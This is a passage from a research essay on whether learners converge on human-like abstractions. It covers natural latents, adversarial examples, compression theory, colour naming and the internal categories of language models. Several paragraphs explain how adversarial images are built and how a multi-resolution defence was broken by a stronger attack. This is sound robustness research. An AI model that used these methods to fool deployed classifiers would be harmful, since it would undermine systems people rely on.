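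Even a good natural latent guarantees translation in only one direction. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same majority, so the majority is redundant to within about 0.06 bits. The bias mediates between the batches, and by the theorem it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the majority does not determine the bias, since a majority of heads is compatible with almost any bias above one half.

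A machine's latents could likewise contain much more than ours. Its latent for the gas might be the temperature together with the exact position of every molecule in one chunk. We could recover the temperature from that latent, but not the positions from the temperature. So the theorem gives us reason to hope that we can find our natural concepts inside a machine, but little reason to hope that we can understand its other concepts. If we swap Alice and Bob, the guarantee covers a machine's concept only if the concept is natural, people predict the observables as well as the machine does, and people can already explain those observables. A pattern that only the machine has noticed is likely to fail the last two conditions.

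Finally, a translation can exist without being practical to compute. Chan and colleagues had already made this point about Wentworth's earlier results with the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse, even though the two versions contain exactly the same information and each is a function of the other. Wentworth fully agreed and was already working on the problem in 2023, but the 2025 theorem still deals only with information, not with how hard the translation is to compute. A network is unlikely to encrypt its concepts by accident, but it could easily store them in a form whose translation takes far more steps than any person could follow, and the theorem would still hold.

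### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

Chan and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible and important, but they disputed Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80% complete. One of their objections was that natural abstractions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both about a metre to the right of some point or both about a metre to the left. We can work out the side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. We can then work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant.

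Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide up the world, because influences travel locally. On this view, it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, and an agent does not sense such mixtures. One critic answered that physicists reasonably describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, even though these variables mix the positions of all the particles. The critic added that many small local changes of variables can combine into a change that spans the whole system.

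*Natural Latents* leaves this dispute open, since it assumes that the two agents agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The split matters even in the paper's own examples. The bias of a die is a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, but the error bound is poor if each roll is a separate observable and much better if the first 500 rolls form one observable and the last 500 the other.

Chan and colleagues also objected that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite limits. In Wentworth's telephone theorem, information passes along an endless chain of variables, each depending only on the one before. The chain eventually loses any information it does not carry perfectly. Suppose a chain of devices copies the coin toss, each with a 1% error rate. The tenth copy matches the original 91% of the time, but the hundredth matches it only 57% of the time, and in the limit the copies carry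 no information about the toss. A theory of the limit would therefore leave out a bit that is still very useful ten steps away. Most everyday abstractions are also useful only over a limited range. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy.

Wentworth accepted this objection too, and later added that the finite case had turned out harder than expected. The 2025 paper largely answers the objection, because its theorem applies to two observables at any distance and gives an explicit error bound.

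In 2023 there was also no theorem showing that learners under any kind of training pressure would end up with natural abstractions, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had described the claim about small summaries as basically proven, but conceded having been "a bit overexcited" about it. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that learners should converge, which are reasonable but are not theorems about what training produces. The first is that a natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to use it. The second is that a natural latent contains everything the observables redundantly share, so a system that must cope with the loss of any single input should tend to track it.

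The critics also worried about the lack of experiments. In 2021, Wentworth planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form so they could be compared with human ones. Almost two years later, there had been no major test. Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and preferred to find the right theory quickly before producing evidence that would satisfy academics. AISafety.info considers the available evidence from people, some animals and current AI systems consistent with the hypothesis, but notes that none of it comes from a generally superhuman system.

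### Results from 2026

The redundancy condition above is strict because each observable alone must determine the latent. An older, "stochastic" definition requires only that neither observable reveal anything about the latent that the other does not. Each of the three variables then mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that this condition is relatively easy to test for in data. However, stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee of translation, and according to the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, they were the reason for an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout an earlier paper. A proof that every stochastic natural latent comes with a strict one would let researchers search for stochastic latents and still get the stronger guarantee.

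Wentworth and Lorell announced such a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. The theorems described above do not depend on that proof. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which shows that if the errors of a stochastic natural latent add up to ε, there is a strict one whose errors add up to at most 1771ε. Language models helped produce the proof over about a month, and a computer checked it in the proof language Lean. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 and proved a version for any number of observables, and another proof showed that the constant cannot be lower than 1.948.

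The result is useful in practice only if the constant is small enough. As a stochastic natural latent, the noisy coin has errors that total about 0.12 bits. Multiplying that by the constant of 96 gives a bound of more than 11 bits, which is useless for a variable that contains only one bit. A constant of 2 would give an informative bound of 0.24 bits.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which other researchers connected to natural latents in March 2026, deals with concepts that have parts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem treats everything that explains the observables as a single latent, whereas condensation allows many latents and attaches each to the set of observations it affects. For example, if data points fall into four clusters that form two groups, one latent might give the position of a group, another the position of a cluster within it, and a third the random displacement of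 a single point. A model scores well when, for every set of observations, the latents that affect the set contain hardly more information than the observations do.

If two models of the same data both score perfectly, the latents in one model that affect every observation in a given set are a function of the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. This result helps address how learners divide information into separate concepts, but a perfect score requires that any single observation reveal every latent that affects it. A single point from a cluster only roughly indicates the cluster's centre, so even this simple example meets the condition only approximately.

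## The view that learners converge only under shared conditions

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs have similar body shapes, although they evolved from very different ancestors. Each needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of moving through water favours one shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that learners come to share abstractions in the same way. Two learners should form similar concepts if they learn from similar data, face similar pressures and pursue similar goals, provided that only a few solutions work well.

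Squid and sharks both hunt in the sea, but they look very different. A shark's shape depends on a backbone, which evolved only once and which squid don't have. Similarly, a concept may depend on a learner's architecture (how its parts are arranged) or on simpler concepts the learner formed earlier. A learner without that architecture or those earlier concepts may form different concepts and do just as well.

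Under this hypothesis, much of the case for natural abstractions holds, and natural latents are one source of convergence. But two learners may agree because of the structure of the world or because of something they share. Agreement between similar learners fits both explanations, so it can't show that learners would converge without shared conditions.

### Four layers of shared environment

The essay divides what learners can share into four layers, and imagines aliens landing on Earth to show what each predicts.

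| Layer | What learners share | Concepts they should share |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Lasting objects, cause and effect, space and time | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure |
| Scale | A world of roughly metres, seconds and kilograms | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles |
| Sensors | The same senses | Concepts suited to those senses, so sonar or smell would favour different ones from sight |
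| Human data | Human text and pictures, or direct study of Earth | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Every layer is under pressure to compress, because computation always uses resources. Someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it again for sheep and coins.

If this layered account is right, a learner cut off from human data should lack the concepts of "promise" and "money" but still have arithmetic. Today's AI systems are a poor test of this because most learn from what humans have recorded about the world, and so share all four layers with us to some degree.

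### Image classifiers under attack

The essay's main case is image classification. A network trained on labelled photographs usually labels new ones as people would. But a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make it mislabel a photograph with high confidence, even though people still see the same object. In an early case that the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

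Such pictures are called adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker typically calculates which direction to change each pixel to raise the network's score for a wrong label, then repeats this while keeping the total change small. According to the essay, the network and the people have learned different abstractions that match on ordinary photographs, and the attack finds a picture on which they differ.

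The gap between people and networks may be narrower than it looks. Buckner cites an experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly. In another, people looked at nonsense images that had fooled networks and guessed the networks' labels. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks often rely on real regularities in photographs that people can't see. Many researchers had assumed that adversarial examples exploit random quirks that networks memorise from their training data.

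Their definitions are simplest with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates positively with the label, so that E[y f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change δ that the rules allow, so that E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

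For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Each pixel is on average half a level brighter than usual when y = +1 and half a level darker when y = −1, but also varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Nobody could see this half-level difference. But if a network adds up each pixel's difference from its usual brightness, the total has a mean of 5,000y and a standard deviation of 5,000, so its sign gives the correct label 84% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel one level toward the opposite label changes the mean to −5,000y, which makes the feature wrong 84% of the time. Training a network only for accuracy gives it no incentive to use ears or a tail rather than a feature like this.

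Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave each training image a random new label, and altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might therefore be labeled a cat in the new training set. They then trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

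If the alterations were meaningless, the fresh networks should have scored about 10% by chance. They scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Some of this accuracy might have come from visible features that still correlated slightly with the new labels. A second version ruled that out by giving every image in a class the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labelled as cats, a person who learned from the set would call every dog a cat and get nearly everything wrong in the test. The networks still scored 43.7%.

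A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests comparing two learners by training one on the other's labels and checking whether they generalise in the same way. The second version comes close to that test. New networks learned much of how the first network used the label "cat", while a person would have learned something else.

This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. So networks can converge on patterns that people don't use. But non-robust features don't explain every attack. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

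### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner accepts that non-robust features are more than noise, but points out that they could still be artefacts, meaning patterns that the method of observation introduces. A lens flare in a photograph helps predict where the sun was, but there was no flare in the scene. But a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Non-robust features might resemble either the flare or the plumage contrasts.

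Buckner connects this to Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful categories such as "green". That is a reason to trust our categories, but it doesn't show that other categories would be less useful for prediction. A network with a different measure of similarity might be a better starting point for some sciences, unless its categories are artefacts.

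Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a feature is an artefact. Researchers could trace which design choices produce it, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that once spoiled computer-generated images. They could check whether very different methods find the same feature. And they could alter the feature and see whether anything else changes. Buckner used to get a visual migraine when cycling through a particular forest in bright sun. The migraine perfectly predicted the forest's presence, but treating it would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if chemists could use a hidden pattern that a network found in proteins to make a protein fold as they wished, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

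The agreement among the five designs is only weak evidence under the second method. All five were image networks trained in much the same way, so their agreement could be an artefact of what they had in common.

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) pursued the first method in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that many attacks exploit superposition, in which features share neurons, as Olah suspected they do in language models. An attacker can set off one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure of superposition.

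On this account, an attack looks like noise because it mixes many unrelated features, each of which might make sense to a person. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn from the altered images because those features are useful. That part is still theory, but if it is right, adversarial examples are better evidence of how networks store concepts than of whether those concepts are alien.

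### A classifier that sees several resolutions

If people and networks form different concepts because they learn under different conditions, making those conditions more alike should make their concepts more alike. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from the observation that people see an object as a series of shifting, partly blurred views, while a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture.

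Their classifier receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, using a voting rule that prevents any one layer from deciding the result, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the intermediate layers still classifying it as a dog.

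Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the classifier was still right under attack about 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and the classifier had not been trained on attacked images. The successful attacks often made sense to people. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that photographs from the internet lead to human-like visual concepts if the architecture makes a network consistent across scales.

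Most of the robustness disappeared under a better attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the classifier's randomness and voting rule hid which direction an attacker should change the pixels in, but did not remove the weak points. They created attack images using a version that simply averaged the layers' predictions, averaging over many random draws, and then used those images against the real classifier. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

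An earlier version of that evaluation, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered image, so the changes could reach 160 levels instead of 8. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier.

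Evidence is mixed on whether the remaining errors look human. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their alterations were easy to interpret, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes, and most people agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. However, he showed only two pictures, and a short list makes agreement easier.

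Adversarial training provides better evidence that concepts depend on learning conditions. The network trains on images altered to fool it, paired with their correct labels, which penalises it for relying on non-robust features. The resulting networks are more robust, and people find their neurons easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features such a network used, and ordinary training on that set also produced a fairly robust network. Changing either the training pressure or the data can therefore make a network's concepts more like ours. In both cases, however, the crucial condition came from people, who decided which changes to an image were too small to matter.

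### Are the shared pressures universal?

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that the essay doesn't clearly separate its view from the stronger natural abstraction hypothesis. The only pressures that matter may be to predict well and to use little time and memory. Nearly every learner faces those pressures, so if they are enough for convergence, almost all capable learners should converge, as the natural abstraction hypothesis says. The commenter also expects learners with different senses to share many abstractions, though each would have some of its own.

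The essay is open to this objection because it also treats compression as a nearly universal pressure. The image classifiers partly answer the objection. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both have to predict labels with limited resources, but they rely on different features even when they have the same architecture and learn from the same photographs. Having to predict one dataset with limited resources is therefore not enough to determine a learner's concepts. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that sorting photographs into ten classes is a very narrow task, and that a learner that had to predict much more of the world would find fragile pixel patterns less useful.

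Another commenter argues that natural categories would require a natural measure of similarity. Two colours may be close together when described by their red, green and blue components but further apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A third commenter replies with the example of points drawn from two groups and then smoothly stretched and bent until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the points still includes which of the two groups each came from, so a learner could recover the groups without the original measure of similarity. This answers the point about clusters, but not the earlier dispute over how to divide the world into separate variables.

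The essay discusses the difference mainly because it bears on moral concepts. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, has learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, handing important decisions to such systems looks safer. If learners converge on it only under narrow conditions, it may match ours in ordinary cases but diverge when a system optimises hard for it, as the concept of an apple does under adversarial attack.

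The commenter who thinks the shared pressures are universal still guesses that human goodness is not a natural abstraction. Another commenter suggests that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it. In reply, a commenter distinguishes moral instincts from moral concepts. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, but they understand both concepts. An AI might likewise learn our concept of goodness without having our instincts.

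## Whether more compute refines the same abstractions or replaces them

A learner with more memory and computing power can use finer categories than people do. If those categories are nested within human ones, as "robin" and "wren" are within "bird", anyone can recover the human category by merging them. But if they cut across human categories, a person may have to give up a familiar category to follow what the learner is doing. The mathematics of lossy compression shows when each of these happens, at least in simple cases.

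### Rate and distortion

A lossy description X̂ of some data X leaves things out to save space, as a compressed photograph does. Its rate is the mutual information I(X; X̂), the number of bits it contains about X. Its distortion is the average error E[d(X, X̂)], where d measures how bad it is to have X̂ in place of X. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the distortion down to D:

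R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

A learner can also trade rate against distortion by minimising I(X; X̂) + βE[d(X, X̂)]. This is the trade-off between loss and capacity described earlier, with capacity measured in bits and β equal to 1/λ. A learner that is penalised less for each bit it uses has a higher β and tolerates less error.

The result depends heavily on the distortion measure d. Squared error is the simplest choice, but *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* measures distortion on a list of questions about the system. It compares the true answers with the best guesses of someone who knows only the summary, and calls the difference the abstraction's "leakiness".

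### Six numbers and eight numbers

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 1 to 6 equally often. It puts each number in a group, remembers only the group, and later guesses the group's average. With two groups, the smallest total squared error is 4, from {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With three groups, the smallest is 1.5, from {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The group {3, 4} takes one number from each of the old groups, so the three groups are not a subdivision of the original two. If the learner kept the old boundary between 3 and 4, its error with three groups would be at least 2.5, for example from {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}.

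As the penalty for using memory gradually falls, β rises. If error is measured as average squared error and each number must go in exactly one group, the learner keeps all six numbers together until β reaches 0.44. It then uses halves until β reaches 1.40, when it replaces the halves with thirds. Above β = 4, it stores every number separately.

Suppose a person sorts numbers into a lower and an upper half, and a machine sorts the same numbers into thirds. The machine stores more information about each number (1.58 bits, against the person's 1 bit), but when it reports the middle third, the person can't tell whether the number is in the lower or upper half.

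For the numbers 1, 2, 11, 12, 101, 102, 111 and 112, by contrast, each finer grouping splits groups in the coarser one, all the way down to single numbers. The best two groups are the four small numbers and the four large ones, with an error of 202. The best three groups split one of those two, and the best four are the neighbouring pairs, with an error of 2.

The gaps in the data determine whether extra groups split the old ones or replace them. The eight numbers have a gap of 89 in the middle, and putting numbers from both sides of it in the same group would produce a large error. Each half has a gap of 9, which is the next best place for a boundary. The numbers 1 to 6 are evenly spaced, so the best boundaries depend only on how many groups the learner can form. We should therefore expect nested categories for things that come in clusters within clusters, as animal species roughly do, and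 shifting boundaries for things that vary smoothly, such as height.

Shifting boundaries matter less when one learner's categories are much finer than the other's. Suppose values are spread evenly along a line and a learner cuts the line into equal groups. A boundary at the midpoint falls inside at most one group. With 101 groups, fewer than 1% of values are in a group that straddles the boundary, so the learner can reconstruct the two halves almost perfectly. But this takes far more groups when things vary in many ways at once. For a flat boundary through a ten-dimensional cube, reducing the share of values in straddling groups to about 1% takes around 100 divisions along each dimension, or 10^20 groups in all.

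### Refining a description in stages

Engineers face the same problem when they send an image that appears blurred and then sharpens. They want the blurred version to be the best possible for its size, and the blurred version plus the later data to be the best possible for their combined size. Equitz and Cover (1991) proved in *Successive Refinement of Information* that both goals can be met exactly when the best coarse description X̂₁ and the best fine description X̂₂ can form a Markov chain X → X̂₂ → X̂₁, meaning that someone who has the fine description can produce the coarse one without looking at X again. The six numbers fail this test because nobody can work out the half from "3 or 4".

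Equitz and Cover give the example of a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve, which has no gaps. The best one-bit description gives the number's sign. The best two-bit description also splits each half, at about 0.98 and −0.98. The best three-bit description has eight groups, but its nearest boundary to 0.98 is at about 1.05, so even here the finer categories cut across the coarser ones.

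The problem disappears if the engineer encodes long blocks of such numbers together, because the description can then always be refined in stages. This helps with sending images, but probably not with ordinary concepts, because people usually have to classify one thing at a time.

Even long blocks don't always help. Equitz and Cover also describe a source that produces 1, 2 or 3, where 2 appears less than about 17% of the time, and they measure the absolute size of the error instead of its square. A very coarse description often gives the value as 2, because that is never off by more than 1. A somewhat finer description uses only 1 and 3. A nearly perfect description needs 2 again to record the actual 2s. A category can therefore be useful to a crude learner, useless to a better one and useful again to an even better one.

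Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, proved that with squared error and long blocks, a description refined in stages never needs to exceed the minimum rate by more than half a bit per number at each stage. Half a bit is a large addition for a learner limited to one or two bits per number, but a small one for a learner that can use twenty. A capable learner that already had human categories could therefore keep them with relatively few extra bits. A learner that started from nothing would have no reason to adopt them unless they helped with its task.

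### The information bottleneck

Squared error treats every difference between two numbers as important in itself. Usually a learner cares about X only because it helps to predict something else, Y. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, replaces the distortion with a measure of this. The learner chooses a summary T of X that minimises

I(X; T) − βI(T; Y).

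The best summary T of X minimizes I(X; T) − βI(T; Y), where I(X; T) is the number of bits that T keeps about X and I(T; Y) is the number of bits that T gives about Y. When β is 1 or less, the best summary puts everything in one category. As β rises, categories split.

For example, suppose X is a toy block that is red or blue and also round or square, with all four combinations equally common. Y is a pair of lights. The first light indicates the block's colour correctly 90% of the time, and the second indicates its shape correctly 70% of the time. It is worth using memory to distinguish such a property once β exceeds 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate of the corresponding light. The learner therefore ignores both properties until β reaches 1.56, then starts to distinguish colours, and starts to distinguish shapes as well at 6.25. The new categories are nested within the old ones, so red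 blocks are divided into red round blocks and red square blocks.

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) notes that the β values at which such splits happen depend only on the joint distribution of X and Y, not on the model. This supports the view that the world determines which abstractions are useful, but only among learners predicting the same Y. If the learner had to predict only the first light and later only the second, its best summary would change from colour alone to shape alone, and nothing in the old summary would help with the new one. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) uses two independent variables in this way to prove that refinement can fail when the target changes.

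Refinement can also fail when the target stays the same. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, compare this to teaching, where students who continue must sometimes unlearn a beginner's account that was reasonable for those who stop there. They proved that refinement always works when X and Y each have two values, when they are jointly Gaussian, and when X completely determines Y. In randomly generated problems where X and Y each had three values, refinement often failed, but the information the finer summary had to discard was typically ten to a hundred times smaller than the total information processed. The losses often changed sharply around the values of β where a category split.

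These losses look milder than the jump from halves to thirds, partly because the bottleneck allows fuzzy categories. A number near a boundary can belong partly to both groups, so the boundary can move gradually. The experiments were tiny, and Charvin and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to problems as large as those neural networks handle.

Real data can be quite compressible under this method. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) applied a version of it to 300 informative words from online newsgroup posts and found that 16 word clusters preserved most of the information.

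### Colour names as compression

Colour is a good test of these ideas because it varies smoothly and languages divide it differently. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with data from American English. It models naming as a game in which a speaker has a colour in mind, slightly blurred because people cannot tell very similar colours apart, and chooses a word for it. A listener then infers the colour as accurately as the word allows. In the bottleneck formula, X is the speaker's blurred idea, T is the word and Y is the colour itself.

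For each language, the researchers looked for the value of β at which the best possible naming system came closest to the real one. They tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers need to refer to each colour. The languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measured complexity by counting colour terms. The predicted systems also resembled the real ones, with an average difference of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the older theory.

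*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) concluded that small changes in β alone account for much of the variation between languages. As β rises, the number of categories in the best system changes in a series of abrupt steps. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replicated the model and found that real languages cluster towards the simpler end of the curve. A learner with more capacity could therefore go much further along the curve than any language has.

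The method also works outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found near-optimal compression in names for household containers and animals. However, *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that the theory usually assumes an ideal listener and a noiseless channel, which isn't always realistic.

These results are good evidence that people's categories are a sensible response to limited capacity. They are weaker evidence about whether other learners would choose the same categories, because the colour model measures distance in a space designed to match human vision, and a learner with different eyes would start from another space. The efficiency scores also don't measure whether a richer language's categories are nested in those of a simpler one, so being close to the optimum doesn't show that they are.

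But the result doesn't seem to require a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' naming systems balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols, which forced them to compress. A network's internal activity isn't restricted in this way, so its internal concepts may be much more complex than its words.

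### How language models group everyday things

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal categories of more than 40 language models with human ones. The human data came from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

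The researchers grouped each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the clusters' agreement with those categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The models averaged about 0.45 with their input representations and about 0.55 at whichever layer agreed best. Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

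Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the researchers tested whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer to its representation of "bird". The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models built to predict the next word.

Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories C by

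I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

with β set to 1. This is the same trade-off as in the example with six numbers, except that each item's position is its representation in the model. All the clusters taken from models scored better than the human categories. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because they support flexible reasoning.

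That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. The clustering method, k-means, forms groups that keep squared distances in the model's own space small, so it would be surprising if categories that people formed for other reasons did better there. The colour studies used a model of human perception instead and found human categories close to optimal. Both findings can be true, since categories that are efficient in one space may be inefficient in another.

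The agreement scores are more informative, but they concern broad categories, and because the number of clusters was fixed at the human number, they can't show what a model does with finer ones. The best evidence on change over time comes from Shani and colleagues, who examined 57 copies of OLMo-7B saved throughout its training. Agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps. It kept rising slowly over the next 400,000, while the layer that best matched human categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd. More training changed where the model stored these categories but did not replace them.

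### Limited time as well as limited memory

The compression theories above charge a learner for storing information but let it calculate for free. A learner with limited time may need concepts that a faster one can do without. Epiplexity, the observer-dependent measure of information introduced earlier, takes this limit into account, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines it as follows. Let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within time T. For random data X, the best of these programs is

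P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }, over P in 𝒫_T.

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, measures the structure that the observer can find and use. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measures what still looks random to the observer.

The researchers tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells that are on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are only eight possible patterns of three cells, so every rule fits in a table with eight entries. The researchers trained networks to look at a row of 64 cells and predict it 48 steps later, with very different results for three rules:

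- Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns. The network quickly learned to predict them and needed little structure to do so.
- Rule 30 produces patterns that looked random to the network, which made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The network kept improving as it trained, and its epiplexity was high.

The paper explains the third result by comparison with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. Its rule is also very short, but it produces recognisable objects such as the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, an observer who knows about gliders moves it 1,000 squares diagonally. An observer who knows only the rule has to update the whole board 4,000 times, which takes four billion cell updates on a board of a million squares. So an observer with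 little time benefits from learning the types of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide, while one with unlimited time can run the rule without any concept of a glider.

The researchers use the Game of Life only as an illustration and have not proved that it meets their formal definition of emergence, but they did test the prediction on rule 54. One type of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. As the computing budget grew, the direct type predicted better and contained more structure. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step type suddenly became the better choice, and epiplexity fell abruptly. The researchers think the step-by-step type had probably learned the simple rule and was running it. They inferred this from how much the networks had learned, rather than by finding gliders or the rule inside them.

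If that is right, more computing power replaced one set of concepts with another, and the old set was not a coarser version of the new one. But the new concept was easier for people to understand. Anyone can read a table with eight entries, even if running it by hand would be tedious. So replacing concepts can make a machine easier for people to understand as well as harder.

According to the paper, such drops should be uncommon in natural data, where a short exact rule is rarely practical to use. For the physical world, that rule would be the impractical quantum-field simulator discussed earlier. With ordinary data and computing budgets, more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

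An experiment with chess records fits this expectation, because extra computing power seems to have added concepts. The researchers trained some networks to read a game's moves and then the final board, and others to read the final board and then work out the moves. With little computing power, both kinds acquired about the same amount of structure, probably just surface statistics. With more, the networks that saw the board first acquired more structure. After further training, they were also better at judging which player was ahead.

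### Features in larger dictionaries

Researchers have looked for finer concepts inside real networks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity x in one layer of the first as a sum of a few features from a dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

Each w is a direction in the space of possible activity, each f is how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the description and the use of many features at once. People can often say what a feature responds to. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, m, so they can see how the features change as the dictionary grows.

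Sometimes a feature splits into narrower ones as the dictionary of features grows. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would just divide the smaller one's features more finely.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features between dictionaries. They used eight dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one makes the description more accurate, the feature contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the description worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that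 information, and the new feature has to replace one or more of the existing ones.
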